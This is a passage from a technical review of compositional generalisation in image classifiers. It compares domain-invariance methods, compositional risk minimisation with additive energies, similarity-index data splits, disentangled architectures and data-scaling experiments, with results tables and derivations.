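The failure was much worse for quickdraw, a style of very rough line drawings. One model recognised 50.7% of these drawings for classes it had seen in that style, and 1.7% for classes it hadn't. The researchers thought that captions naming the style might be separating quickdraw images from the rest, so they removed the style names. The final features of quickdraw images then lay closer to those of other styles, but accuracy on the missing pairs fell to 0.7%. The earlier layers still processed quickdraw images somewhat differently. This is a problem for invariance methods that match only the final features, since two styles can have similar final features without sharing the earlier processing that would let knowledge of one help with the other.

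The invariance methods that Zhang and colleagues tested also appear in a comparison on photographs and drawings. Yang and colleagues created benchmarks that test every pair of domain and class equally, including some pairs with no training images. Their method, BoDA, pulls together the features of the same class in different domains, and corrects for how many images each pair has. Because it matches domains class by class, it doesn't push red sevens towards yellow zeros as CORAL might. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) added a method called RC-Align, which uses a similar penalty and repeatedly holds out one training domain to train the model to adapt to a new one. The table shows accuracy on the missing pairs only. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and TerraIncognita contains pictures of wild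 animals from cameras at four locations.

| Method | VLCS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 32.9% | 63.3% | 14.4% |
| IRM | 33.5% | 56.7% | 20.1% |
| CORAL | 34.5% | 65.0% | 11.0% |
| DANN | 38.0% | 61.7% | 13.3% |
| Fish | 35.6% | 61.7% | 13.7% |
| Mixup | 29.2% | 60.0% | 12.2% |
| BoDA, best version | 43.3% | 66.7% | 21.7% |
| RC-Align | 39.4% | 56.7% | 21.4% |

On pairs with many training images, ERM scored between 85% and 88% on all three benchmarks. BoDA beat ERM on the missing pairs of all three, although its lead on Office-Home is smaller than the margin of error on ERM's result (±7 points). None of the four invariance methods beat ERM on the missing pairs of all three, which agrees with the results on coloured digits.

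RC-Align has the highest accuracy over all pairs on each of these benchmarks, about one point above BoDA. On the missing pairs, which Yeom and colleagues report separately only in an appendix, it is less accurate than BoDA on VLCS and Office-Home and about as accurate on TerraIncognita. An overall average can therefore improve without any progress on combination shift.

The comparison of missing pairs does not include EDT or MixStyle, the two methods that did well on coloured digits. In Yeom and colleagues' tests on entirely new domains, MixStyle averaged 66.9% over four collections, compared with 68.9% for ERM. Those tests address a different problem, but their results give little reason to expect that mixing styles would work as well on photographs as it did on coloured digits.

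## Birds and backgrounds with one group removed

In Waterbirds, the background is a misleading clue, like the colour of the digits, because most waterbirds in the training images are on water and most landbirds are on land. Mahajan and colleagues removed one of the four combinations of bird type and background at a time from the 4,795 training images and from the validation images. They kept all 5,794 test images and averaged the results over the four removals.

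The researchers also left the missing group out of the validation images, because they used those images to choose settings such as the learning rate. Including the group would have given the models indirect information about it. They adapted five other datasets in a similar way.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Nuisance factor | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land in the background | 4 |
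| CelebA | whether a person has blond hair | sex | 4 |
| MetaShift | cat or dog | indoors or outdoors | 4 |
| MultiNLI | whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | negation words | 6 |
| CivilComments | whether a text is toxic | which of eight demographic identities it concerns | 16 |
| NICO++ | one of 60 classes | one of six contexts | 360 |

NICO++ already lacked 23 of its groups in training because the standard procedure drops groups with fewer than 75 images. The researchers removed the same 23 from the validation set.

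### Adding energies

Their method, compositional risk minimisation (CRM), assumes a particular form for the distribution of images in each group. An *energy* is a number that is low when an image fits a description and high when it does not. CRM assumes that each factor has its own energy and that these add up:

$$p(x \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z(z)} \exp\big(-E(x, z)\big), \qquad E(x, z) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i(x, z_i).$$

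The *partition function* $Z(z)$ is the number that makes the probabilities in each group total one.

Adding energies acts as a logical "and". *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) illustrates this with two sets, each with an energy that is zero for its members and large for everything else. The sum is zero only for members of both sets. For a waterbird on land, one energy scores the bird and the other the background.

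This does not mean that the pixels add up. Each energy can be any function of the whole image, so a bird can hide part of the background. The assumption only rules out an energy that depends on the pairing itself. If the missing group is waterbirds on land, it implies that

$$p(x \mid \text{waterbird, land}) \;\propto\; \frac{p(x \mid \text{waterbird, water})\; p(x \mid \text{landbird, land})}{p(x \mid \text{landbird, water})}.$$

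This is the farmer's multiplicative rule, applied to the probability of each image. In the earlier example with four Gaussian groups, the rule correctly puts the centre of the missing group at (−1, −1). A mixture of the three seen groups could not do this, because it would only contain images typical of one of them. Some earlier work on distribution shift assumed that the test data are such a mixture, or a weighted sum of the training distributions.

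### From the seen groups to all groups

Calculating $Z(z)$ directly would require summing over every possible image. CRM avoids this by training a classifier instead of an image generator.

1. **Calculate the energies.** A network already trained on other data (ResNet-50 for images, BERT for text) converts the input into features, and a linear layer converts these into one energy per factor value. Waterbirds needs four energies. NICO++ needs 66, although it has 360 groups.

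2. **Train on the seen groups.** Each group gets the score $-E(x, z) + \log \hat{p}(z) - B(z)$, where $\hat{p}(z)$ is its share of the training data and $B(z)$ is an adjustable bias. The model exponentiates the scores and divides by their total to get probabilities. Training minimises the usual classification error, but the model has to predict the whole group, including the background.

3. **Calculate a new bias for every group.** This takes an average over the training inputs:

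$$B^\star(z) = \log\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\!\left[\frac{\exp(-E(x, z))}{\sum_{\tilde{z} \in \mathcal{Z}^{\text{train}}} \exp\big(-E(x, \tilde{z}) + \log \hat{p}(\tilde{z}) - B(\tilde{z})\big)}\right].$$

4. **Give every group the same prior.** The model replaces $\hat{p}(z)$ with one divided by the number of groups, so an unseen group no longer starts with a probability of zero. It then adds up the probabilities over backgrounds to get the probability of each kind of bird.

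Suppose a photograph shows a duck on grass, and the model gives it energies of 1 for waterbird, 4 for landbird, 1 for land and 3 for water. These numbers and the training shares below are invented, and all the biases are equal.

| Group | Total energy | exp(−energy) | Share in training | Prior in step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waterbird, water | 4 | 0.0183 | 20% | 25% |
| landbird, land | 5 | 0.0067 | 75% | 25% |
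| landbird, water | 7 | 0.0009 | 5% | 25% |
| waterbird, land | 2 | 0.1353 | 0% | 25% |

After step 2, the model assigns "waterbird" a probability of 42%, so it would classify the duck as a landbird. With the equal prior, the probability rises to 95%, mostly because of the group missing from training.

In practice the biases are not equal, and the missing group's bias matters a great deal. As *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* points out, adding a constant to an energy does not change the distribution it defines, but does change that distribution's weight when it is combined with others. An error of 2 in a group's bias changes that group's odds by a factor of about seven. The correct bias is $\log Z(z)$, but step 2 can fit it only for groups with training data.

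Step 3 calculates it for the others. If the model has learned the energies and biases of the seen groups exactly, the denominator in the formula is the density of the image in the training data, $p(x)$. The average is then

$$\int p(x)\, \frac{\exp(-E(x, z))}{p(x)}\, dx = \int \exp(-E(x, z))\, dx = Z(z).$$

(A classifier can't tell whether the same function of $x$ has been added to the energy of every group, but any such function cancels in the ratio.)

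This is a form of importance weighting. It can work for a group with no training images because it weights images rather than groups, and the theory assumes that every image has nonzero density under the training distribution. With a finite training set, though, the average could depend heavily on the few images that look most like the missing group.

### Which missing groups are within reach

To decide which groups the model can predict, Mahajan and colleagues write each one as a list of zeros and ones, with one position for each factor value. In the order waterbird, landbird, water, land, a waterbird on land is (1, 0, 0, 1). It is a weighted sum of the three seen groups:

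$$\underbrace{(1,0,1,0)}_{\text{waterbird, water}} - \underbrace{(0,1,1,0)}_{\text{landbird, water}} + \underbrace{(0,1,0,1)}_{\text{landbird, land}} = \underbrace{(1,0,0,1)}_{\text{waterbird, land}}.$$

The *discrete affine hull* of the seen groups contains every group that is a weighted sum of them whose weights add up to one. The weights can be negative, and for the removed group they are +1, −1 and +1.

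If a learned model has additive energies and matches the true distribution in every seen group, it also matches the true distribution in every group in the hull. The proof has three steps:

- Two densities of this form can be equal only if their energies differ by a constant. The learned energy of each seen group is therefore the true energy plus some $C(z)$ that does not depend on the image.
- The energy of a missing group in the hull is the same weighted sum of the seen energies in both models. The two energies for the missing group therefore also differ by a constant, which is the weighted sum of the $C(z)$.
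- Such a constant multiplies the density of every image by the same factor. Both densities have to total one, so the partition function cancels the factor and the densities are equal.

A second theorem shows that CRM's classifier gives the correct probabilities at test time if step 2 learns the exact training probabilities for every possible input and the prior in step 4 is correct.

With two factors, the hull has a simple picture. Draw a node for each factor value and an edge for each seen pair. A missing pair is in the hull exactly when a path connects its two values. In Waterbirds, the path from waterbird to land goes through water and landbird. In the grid of colours and digits, green is connected to 2 through 0 and red, so

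(green, 2) = (green, 0) − (red, 0) + (red, 2).

The signs alternate along the path, so the values in the middle cancel. (Mahajan and colleagues instead use seen pairs as nodes, with edges between pairs that share a value, and credit Dong and Ma with the version that uses values as nodes.) The same condition applies to a table with an additive rule, and the farmer's 4 + 3 − 2 = 5 follows such a path.

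Connecting $n$ nodes takes at least $n - 1$ edges. Five colours and ten digits make 15 nodes, so reaching all 50 pairs takes at least 14 seen pairs. This matches the paper's count of $2d - 1$ pairs for two factors with $d$ values each. The AXIS split of the coloured digits has exactly 14 pairs, and they connect every value.

More pairs may still not be enough. Suppose red and green occur only with the digits 0 to 4, and blue, yellow and purple only with 5 to 9. Training then covers 25 pairs and includes every colour and digit, but no path connects red to 7. A model could add any function $\alpha(x)$ to the energies of red and green and subtract it from those of the digits 0 to 4. The sums for the seen pairs would stay the same, but the energy of a red 7 would change by $\alpha(x)$. Mahajan and colleagues use this freedom to prove that a model can fit the training data perfectly and still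 be wrong outside the hull, though they don't prove that every model that fits the data is wrong there.

The graph is not sufficient for three or more factors. Suppose there are three factors with values 0 and 1, and the seen combinations are 000, 110, 101 and 011. No two of these differ in just one factor, but 111 is still half the sum of the last three, minus half of 000, and similar sums give the remaining combinations. Four is the minimum number of seen combinations here. For $m$ factors with $d$ values each, the minimum is $m(d-1) + 1$, which is 91 for ten factors with ten values each.

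### How many random combinations are enough

Nobody usually chooses the training combinations so carefully. Mahajan and colleagues also consider combinations drawn uniformly at random, with repeats allowed. They prove that

$$2c\,(md + d \log d)$$

draws are enough to bring all $d^m$ combinations into the hull, with a probability above $1 - 1/c$, if $d$ is sufficiently large. One can choose any $c$ above 1, and $c = 20$ gives a probability of 95%.

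In the proof, each draw outside the current hull adds one dimension to it, which can happen at most $m(d-1)$ times. While the hull contains no more than half of the combinations, each draw has at least an even chance of falling outside it. Once the hull contains more than half, fewer than $d$ dimensions remain, and the $d \log d$ term accounts for the draws needed to add them.

The paper's appendix gives a slightly larger bound, $2cd(m + 1 + \ln d)$. For ten factors with ten values each, which make ten billion combinations, the bound gives about 5,300 draws for 95% certainty. The expected number of draws is at most about 270, and the bound is 20 times larger because it uses Markov's inequality, which is very conservative. The bound is not useful for small grids, since it gives about 2,100 draws for two factors with ten values each, a grid of only 100 cells. Real datasets may also need more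 draws than the bound gives, because some combinations are much more common than others.

CRM still worked on simulated data with additive energies when many combinations were missing from training. With two factors of 10 to 50 values each, training on a fifth of the pairs gave about 90% accuracy on one of the factors, within ten points of the result with all the pairs. With seven to nine binary factors, a tenth of the combinations was enough to stay within ten points.

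### Worst-group accuracy

The main measure on the real datasets is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever test group the model handles worst. That group is often, but not necessarily, the deleted one.

The comparison includes ERM and three methods that, like CRM, use labels for the nuisance factor. Group DRO minimises the error on the group with the largest error. Logit correction adjusts the model's scores for how common each pairing of class and nuisance value is in training. Supervised logit adjustment (sLA) adjusts them for how common each class is within each nuisance value.

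| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Logit correction | sLA | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% | 42.3% | 75.5% | 77.3% | 78.7% |
| CelebA | 39.0% | 67.8% | 57.4% | 57.4% | 81.8% |
| MetaShift | 60.5% | 63.8% | 68.2% | 63.0% | 73.4% |
| MultiNLI | 7.5% | 34.3% | 54.3% | 55.0% | 58.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.9% | 61.6% | 65.7% | 65.6% | 67.9% |
| NICO++ | 35.3% | 36.7% | 35.3% | 33.0% | 40.3% |

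(The paper's main table prints 75.3% for sLA on Waterbirds, but the four results behind it average 77.3%, the figure in the appendix.)

CRM has the highest average on all six datasets, but its lead varies. On Waterbirds it is 1.4 points ahead of sLA, a gap about as large as the standard error of either result. On CelebA it is 14 points ahead of Group DRO. The lead on NICO++ is uncertain because CRM's result has a standard error of 4.3 points. The NICO++ test set averages only about 49 images per group, so one image changes a typical group's accuracy by about two points.

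Deleting a group hurts some methods much more than others. With all four Waterbirds groups in training, Group DRO reaches 87.3%. With one group missing, it does no better than ERM, as expected, since it can only upweight groups that have training examples. CRM falls from 86.0% to 78.7%. With no groups missing, CRM is slightly behind Group DRO and both logit methods on Waterbirds, so its advantage there is specific to combination shift.

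The averages also hide large differences between deletions, as CelebA shows.

| Group deleted from CelebA | ERM | Group DRO | Logit correction | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| women without blond hair | 37.7% | 75.0% | 82.3% | 81.0% |
| men without blond hair | 86.7% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 85.0% |
| women with blond hair | 4.0% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 73.3% |
| men with blond hair | 27.7% | 51.7% | 55.3% | 88.0% |

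Deleting men without blond hair helped ERM, which reached only 52.0% with all four groups in training. This is probably because these men make sex a useful clue to hair colour, so removing them weakens the misleading correlation. CRM never falls below 73%, though it is not the best method for every deletion. Each of the other methods does badly for at least one deletion.

CRM's lead grew when the researchers added three more nuisance factors to CelebA (glasses, hats and earrings), making 32 groups. CRM used a separate energy for each factor, while the other methods treated the four nuisance factors as a single factor with 16 values. CRM's worst-group accuracy was 63.2%, compared with 34.3% for logit correction and 0.9% for ERM. Its average accuracy was 91.0%, nearly four points below ERM's.

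### What the bias and the prior contribute

Mahajan and colleagues also changed one part of CRM at a time. In one version, they skipped step 3 and kept the biases from training, so the missing group's bias was not based on any training data. In another, they replaced the equal prior with each group's actual share of the test set. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | CRM | Biases from training | Actual test shares as prior |
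|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78.7% | 55.7% | 75.2% |
| CelebA | 81.8% | 58.9% | 34.1% |
| MetaShift | 73.4% | 58.7% | 65.1% |
| MultiNLI | 58.7% | 30.4% | 41.4% |
| CivilComments | 67.9% | 52.4% | 48.1% |
| NICO++ | 40.3% | 31.0% | 41.0% |

Skipping step 3 lowered the result on every dataset, by 9 to 28 points. Giving the missing group a fair prior is therefore not enough without a suitable bias.

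Much of CRM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA depends on choosing a prior that treats all groups as equally important. Replacing it with the groups' actual shares of the test set raised average accuracy from 91.1% to 94.3%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 34.1%, below that of ERM. In theory, the correct prior gives the best predictions, and it did improve the average. An equal prior improves accuracy on rare groups but lowers it somewhat on common ones, so someone who mainly cared about the total number of errors would choose the actual shares.

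### Where the guarantee may not apply

CRM needs a label for the nuisance factor on every training example. Mahajan and colleagues call this a key limitation and suggest inferring the labels, as some methods for subpopulation shift do, but leave that to future work.

Additivity is harder to check. In ordinary photographs, a duck's legs are usually hidden when it is on water and visible when it is on land. If the training data contain ducks only on water, the energy for "waterbird" may favour birds without visible legs, and the predicted distribution for waterbirds on land will be wrong. The three seen groups can't reveal this problem, just as the farmer's three known yields couldn't. The same is true of any 14 pairs that connect five colours and ten digits. Each further pair provides one check on the assumption, so a dataset with more than the minimum number of pairs is safer to extrapolate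 from.

The real datasets also test only a small part of the theory. Each is missing at most one group, except NICO++, which is missing 23 of 360, and the remaining groups connect all the factor values. Only the simulations remove most of the combinations, and their energies are additive by construction. Camposampiero and colleagues complain that benchmarks for compositional generalisation often favour efficiency over rigour, a criticism that may apply to deleting one group from an existing dataset.

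More demanding splits exist for models that generate images. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) uses 160 combinations of digit, digit colour and background colour. It holds out four colour pairs for all ten digits, which removes 40 combinations. All 40 are still in the hull. For example, the training set has no cyan digits on deep red, but cyan on navy, minus pink on navy, plus pink on deep red gives the missing pair.

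The same paper holds out 23 of 74 combinations of 14 facial attributes in CelebA. Each of the 23 differs from some seen combination in one attribute. Under additive energies, such a neighbour is not enough, because the seen combinations must also show the effect of changing that attribute. Training a classifier on the other 51 combinations would be a harder test of additivity than removing one group out of four.

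## Rendered objects with several factors

With only four groups of birds and backgrounds, researchers can't vary much how unfamiliar a test combination is. Camposampiero and colleagues could vary this far more because they used six image datasets with many labelled factors and images spread evenly over the combinations. They could leave large parts of the grid of combinations out of training and still have images to test every combination they left out. They trained more than 5,000 models.

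One of the datasets, Shapes3D, contains computer-generated pictures of a single object in a plain room. The floor, the wall and the object each have one of ten colours, and the object has one of eight sizes and four shapes. The models had to predict these five factors, which form 32,000 combinations, but not the viewing angle, which also varied. An answer counted as correct only if all five values were right, so a model that was right 95% of the time on each factor independently would score 77%.

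The other datasets work the same way, with three to six factors to predict. dSprites and I-RAVEN contain flat shapes, CLEVR contains rendered solids, and Cars3D contains renderings of 183 types of car. MPI3D contains photographs of real objects on a robot arm.

### The similarity index

Camposampiero and colleagues use the count of shared values mentioned earlier to define a *similarity index*, $c$, for a whole split of the data. The index is the smallest number of values that any test combination shares with its nearest training combination.

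In an example with three of the Shapes3D factors and two values for each, small, red and cube are ordinary values, while large, blue and ball are reserved. Training may include combinations with at most $c$ reserved values.

| $c$ | Training combinations | Test combinations | Values a large blue ball shares with its nearest training combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | small red cube | the other seven | 0 |
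| 1 | small red cube, large red cube, small blue cube, small red ball | the other four | 1 |
| 2 | all except the large blue ball | large blue ball | 2 |
| 3 | all eight | new images of the same eight | 3 |

At $c = 0$, the values large, blue and ball never occur in training, so this is not combination shift. At $c = 3$, no combination is new. Combination shift lies between these two cases and is hardest at $c = 1$.

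The index $c$ is a minimum, and most test combinations share more than $c$ values with a training combination. At $c = 1$, for example, a large blue cube shares two values with a large red cube. In Shapes3D, the published settings for $c = 1$ imply that 68% of the test combinations share four of their five values with a training combination, and only 0.4% share just one. The split is hard because every test image contains at least two values that never occurred together in training. At $c = 2$, every pair of values has occurred together, but some sets of three have not.

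With the additive energies of the previous section, a model can extrapolate to all these test combinations when $c$ is at least 1. For example, the energy of a large blue ball is the energy of a large red cube, plus that of a small blue cube, plus that of a small red ball, minus twice that of a small red cube. So if networks do worse at $c = 1$ than at $c = 2$, the reason is not that there are too few training combinations for an additive model.

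### Splitting the data once

The procedure for making a split generalises the example:

1. Reserve the last few values of each factor. For $c = 1$ in Shapes3D, these are three of the ten colours for the floor, the wall and the object, two of the eight sizes and one of the four shapes.
2. Go through every set of $c + 1$ factors, and remove any image that has reserved values for all of them. At $c = 1$, these sets are the ten pairs of factors.
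3. Train on the remaining images and test on the removed ones.

A simpler approach, pairwise testing, removes combinations for one pair of factors at a time and trains a model to predict just those two factors. Testing every pair this way takes 10 training runs for Shapes3D and 15 for a dataset with six factors. The new procedure removes the combinations for all the pairs before training, so one model is enough to test them all.

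The drawback of the new procedure is that it removes much more data. The researchers aimed to remove about 40% of the combinations, compared with about 10% in their pairwise tests. Accuracy on the test combinations was 11.6 points lower on average, which is unsurprising given that the models also had more factors to get right. The ranking of the model families was mostly the same.

In pairwise tests, shape and size were hard to predict together in every dataset that included both. On dSprites, 16 of the 18 ordinary models predicted both correctly for fewer than 1% of test images, although nearly all 18 were almost perfect on familiar combinations.

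### Accuracy at each level

The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, trained from scratch. The last column, taken from the $c = 1$ runs, gives its accuracy on new images of familiar combinations.

| Dataset (factors to predict) | $c=0$ | $c=1$ | $c=2$ | $c=3$ | $c=4$ | $c=5$ | Familiar combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (5) | 0% | 85.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – | 100% |
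| dSprites (4) | 0% | 21.4% | 86.7% | 97.9% | – | – | 100% |
| CLEVR (4) | 0% | 24.7% | 45.5% | 71.7% | – | – | 100% |
| MPI3D (6) | 0% | 41.6% | 55.6% | 95.0% | 65.5% | 96.0% | 99.3% |
| Cars3D (3) | 0% | 33.9% | 51.0% | – | – | – | 92.9% |
| I-RAVEN (3) | 0% | 11.3% | 17.5% | – | – | – | 100% |

No model scored meaningfully above zero at $c = 0$. Every test image in that condition has at least one value that never appeared in training, and training does not push a classifier toward an answer that was never correct. *On a Built-in Conflict between Deep Learning and Systematic Generalization* (2022) mentions the common explanation that nothing in training raises the bias of the output for an unseen class.

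Accuracy mostly rises with $c$. On MPI3D, however, every model that trained successfully at both $c = 3$ and $c = 4$ did worse at $c = 4$. This may be because each level has its own reserved values, so the test sets differ in more than $c$. A few other low scores reflect failed training. For example, ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network, scored zero on I-RAVEN at $c = 2$, even on the training images.

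Camposampiero and colleagues attribute the trend entirely to the similarity between training and test combinations, arguing that the amount and variety of training data stayed fixed. The training data did stay roughly fixed for Shapes3D between $c = 1$ and $c = 4$, where their settings leave 57% to 62% of the combinations for training. It can't stay fixed for CLEVR because its factors have too few values, and the training share rises from 61% at $c = 1$ to 81% at $c = 3$. Some of the improvement on CLEVR may therefore come from having more data.

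### Why fused factors can pass an easy split

A network may learn "large ball" as a single feature, with no separate features for "large" and "ball". At $c = 2$, the training images include large red balls and small blue cubes, so the network can still represent a large blue ball by combining its feature for large balls with its feature for blue. At $c = 1$, the training images contain no large balls, so the network has no feature for them.

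In general, a network that fuses $n$ factors can succeed only when $c$ is at least $n$, so only $c = 1$ requires a network to keep every factor separate. A high score at $c = 2$ is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned size independently of shape.

The results on dSprites fit this account. DenseNet-161, another convolutional network, scored 99% at $c = 2$ and 36% at $c = 1$. However, accuracy alone can't show which features a network uses. Fused pairs also don't explain why ResNet-18 did badly on I-RAVEN even at $c = 2$, where it had seen every pair of values.

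### Which models did better

The next table compares model families at $c = 1$. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple network with no components designed for images, and Swin is a transformer. The pretrained ResNet-101 learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet-1k before fine-tuning on each dataset. The explicitly disentangled (ED) model consists of a separate ResNet-18 for each factor.

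| Model | Shapes3D | dSprites | CLEVR | MPI3D | Cars3D | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 68.8% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 4.5% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.1% | 21.3% | 36.0% | 42.5% | 35.0% | 34.1% |
| ResNet-101, pretrained | 67.6% | 8.6% | 15.2% | 27.7% | 10.2% | 7.7% |
| DenseNet-161 | 78.7% | 36.1% | 28.3% | 57.9% | 40.4% | 6.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 88.5% | 35.2% | 23.0% | 39.3% | 30.1% | 42.4% |
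| Swin-Base | 83.4% | 37.7% | 11.1% | 37.0% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| ED | 96.1% | 61.3% | 54.0% | 70.8% | 46.7% | 76.1% |

ED ranked first on all six datasets, and none of the ordinary families was consistently second. The MLP's scores on CLEVR and MPI3D are weak evidence of how it handles new combinations, because it also failed to learn the training images.

Pretraining on photographs from about a thousand categories lowered ResNet-101's accuracy on every dataset. This result does not cover models trained on images and captions from across the web.

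Longer training did not close the gap. Networks sometimes generalise suddenly, long after memorising their training data, so the researchers trained ResNet-101 for up to 240 times as many steps on three datasets. Its performance either levelled off below perfect or got worse, even on familiar combinations. An adjustable activation function (the nonlinear step between layers) raised ResNets' scores in pairwise tests, by an average of 13 points for ResNet-50, but slightly lowered ConvNeXt's average.

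Some of the lost accuracy came from choosing when to stop training. The researchers kept the version of each model that did best on familiar combinations. In the pairwise tests, that version scored an average of 9.3 points lower on new combinations than the best version from the same run. Setting aside one training combination to guide the choice did no better, leaving a gap of 10.0 points.

### Do disentangled representations help?

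A *disentangled representation* is an internal description of an input in which separate parts encode separate factors. If an object changes from red to blue, only the part for colour should change. A network with such a representation could plausibly handle a new combination, since each part would hold a familiar value.

Early evidence did not support this. Montero and colleagues (2021) tested variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn without labels to compress images into a few numbers and reconstruct them. According to Camposampiero and colleagues' summary, more disentanglement did not necessarily improve compositional generalisation. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) cites this work and a 2022 study by Xu and colleagues as evidence that the two are uncorrelated in VAEs, or even inversely correlated. It notes that both studies represented each factor with a single number,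 and argues that a factor needs a vector.

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, extended the question to supervised learning. They tested more than 2,000 models, covering 17 approaches, on dSprites, Shapes3D, MPI3D and a set of generated celebrity faces. For approaches that learned disentangled representations with little or no supervision, they froze the representation and trained a small network to predict the factors from it. The other approaches learned the factors directly from labels, with or without pretraining. All of them struggled and did much worse on realistic images than on artificial ones.

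That finding covers several kinds of test. When a factor's value was outside the training range, models tended to predict a value they had already seen. If only one factor was out of range, they usually still predicted the others correctly. The tests of new combinations removed one corner of the grid, which corresponds to the easiest level of combination shift on the later index.

Schott and colleagues suggest that disentanglement may fail to help because the proofs that some methods recover the true factors hold only for the training distribution. A representation could separate size and shape perfectly on every familiar combination but mix them up on an unseen one, such as a large ball. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) cites later work by Montero and colleagues in which highly disentangled models still failed when the factors interacted. Shape and size may interact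 in this way, since the pixels that distinguish a heart from an ellipse depend on the object's size.

The 2025 results don't overturn these findings. Camposampiero and colleagues did not test whether more disentangled representations lead to higher accuracy. They built separation into the network and trained it with labels, which clearly helped, but ED still got more than a third of the test images wrong on dSprites and about half on CLEVR and Cars3D. They got results similar to those of Schott and colleagues on Shapes3D and dSprites and much better ones on MPI3D, but they can't explain the improvement because the earlier models predicted numbers rather than classes and differed in several other ways.

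*Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization* (Redhardt, 2025) reports that when networks do generalise to new combinations of familiar task components, a linear readout can recover the components from their internal activity. This is a weaker property than disentanglement, because a linear readout can also recover a factor from a representation that mixes it with others, as in the earlier action-recognition experiment.

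### Sharing most of the network

ED's advantage probably comes from more than its size. Its average over the six datasets at $c = 1$ is 67.5%, compared with 36.4% for a single ResNet-18 and 43.8% for the much deeper ResNet-152. ED also has a readout that treats neighbouring values, such as adjacent sizes, as similar, which helped considerably on dSprites. Separation itself seems to matter too, since networks in the experiments of *On a Built-in Conflict between Deep Learning and Systematic Generalization* generalised less well to new combinations when their outputs shared more layers.

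But a separate network for each factor quickly becomes expensive. *Attribute Invariant Networks* (AINs) are Camposampiero and colleagues' compromise. For factor $i$, the output is

$$f_i(x) = g_i\big(m(h_i(x))\big),$$

where the encoder $h_i$ and the classifier $g_i$ belong to that factor alone, and $m$ is a large middle section that all factors share. In the experiments, $h_i$ was just the first layer of a ResNet-18. The middle section processes each factor's features separately, so an AIN saves parameters but still has to repeat most of the computation for every factor.

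The name refers to the goal of predicting each factor in a way that is invariant to all the others. The researchers prove only that an error in predicting colour does not directly affect the encoder for shape, because no training signal passes from one to the other. The shape encoder can still learn to use colour as a clue when missing pairs make the two correlated. The researchers acknowledge that neither AIN nor ED guarantees full separation.

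The table shows the results on four of the datasets at $c = 1$.

| Model | CLEVR | MPI3D | Cars3D | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 24.7% | 41.6% | 33.9% | 11.3% |
| AIN | 54.3% | 54.0% | 43.9% | 66.2% |
| ED | 54.0% | 70.8% | 46.7% | 76.1% |

The reported gain of 23.43% is the average difference in accuracy between AIN and ResNet-18, in percentage points. It depends heavily on I-RAVEN, where the gain was 55 points and ResNet-18 was an unusually weak baseline. ConvNeXt-Small reached 44.9% on I-RAVEN. On MPI3D, an ordinary DenseNet-161 reached 57.9%, which was better than AIN, although one could presumably build an AIN from a DenseNet too.

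The parameter figures are also relative to a single ResNet-18. AIN adds 6.4% to 16%, depending on the dataset, while the researchers give ED's overhead as 300% to 600% for three to six factors. Six networks have 600% of the parameters of one, an increase of 500%, so the ED figure appears to be its total size rather than the increase. Either way, AIN achieves about three quarters of ED's average gain with a small fraction of the extra parameters.

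Both designs need a label for every factor they separate. To test them with poorer labels, the researchers removed the labels for colour and horizontal position from MPI3D, and corrupted two of the remaining labels in 10% of the training images. At $c = 1$, ED scored 71.1%, AIN 46.8% and an ordinary ResNet-50 38.1%. At $c = 2$, AIN and ED both scored 67.6%, ten points above ResNet-50.

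## Large pretrained image models

Separating the factors by design requires a label for each one, which the web images used to train models like CLIP don't have. Scale might still solve the problem, either because a large enough collection leaves few combinations missing or because a network trained on it learns to represent each factor separately, so that missing combinations matter less. Small experiments can distinguish between these possibilities because researchers decide exactly which combinations the network sees.

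### More images or more combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, used grids of two factors with $n$ values each. Every value occurred in exactly $k$ training combinations, so the training set covered $nk$ of the $n^2$ combinations. This let them independently vary the number of images, the number of values and the share of combinations seen in training. They trained a network, usually a ResNet-50 from scratch, to predict the values of both factors, while unlabelled properties such as position varied freely. They kept whichever version of each network did best on the test images, so their results are optimistic.

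When each factor had three values and each value appeared in two training combinations, the networks were almost perfect on the six combinations seen in training. On the three unseen combinations, accuracy fell by up to 95 points, although every dataset had at least one factor whose accuracy fell by only 3 to 17 points. On coloured digits, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78 points, to below the 33% expected from guessing. This is probably because each colour lacks exactly one digit in training. A network that uses colour to rule out that digit does slightly better in training but is wrong on every unseen combination.

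To test whether more images alone would help, the researchers showed each value in only one combination and used up to four times as many images. Accuracy on the unseen combinations stayed 60 to 80 points below accuracy on the familiar ones. This result was almost inevitable because, if every red digit is a 0, every green one a 1 and every blue one a 2, more images of the same three combinations cannot help a model tell colour and digit apart. A repeat on MPI3D's photographs of real objects is better evidence because each value occurred in two combinations, and more images did not help there either.

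The clearest comparison of coverage fixes the number of images at 60,000. FunnySprites is a set of abstract shapes made for the study, and ViT is a transformer.

| Dataset | Network | Combinations in training | Training images | Accuracy on missing combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | ResNet-50 | 40% | 60,000 | 66.0% |
| Coloured digits | ResNet-50 | 80% | 60,000 | 95.1% |
| Coloured digits | ViT | 40% | 60,000 | 71.0% |
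| Coloured digits | ViT | 80% | 60,000 | 94.5% |
| FunnySprites | ResNet-50 | 93% | 60,000 | 80.1% |
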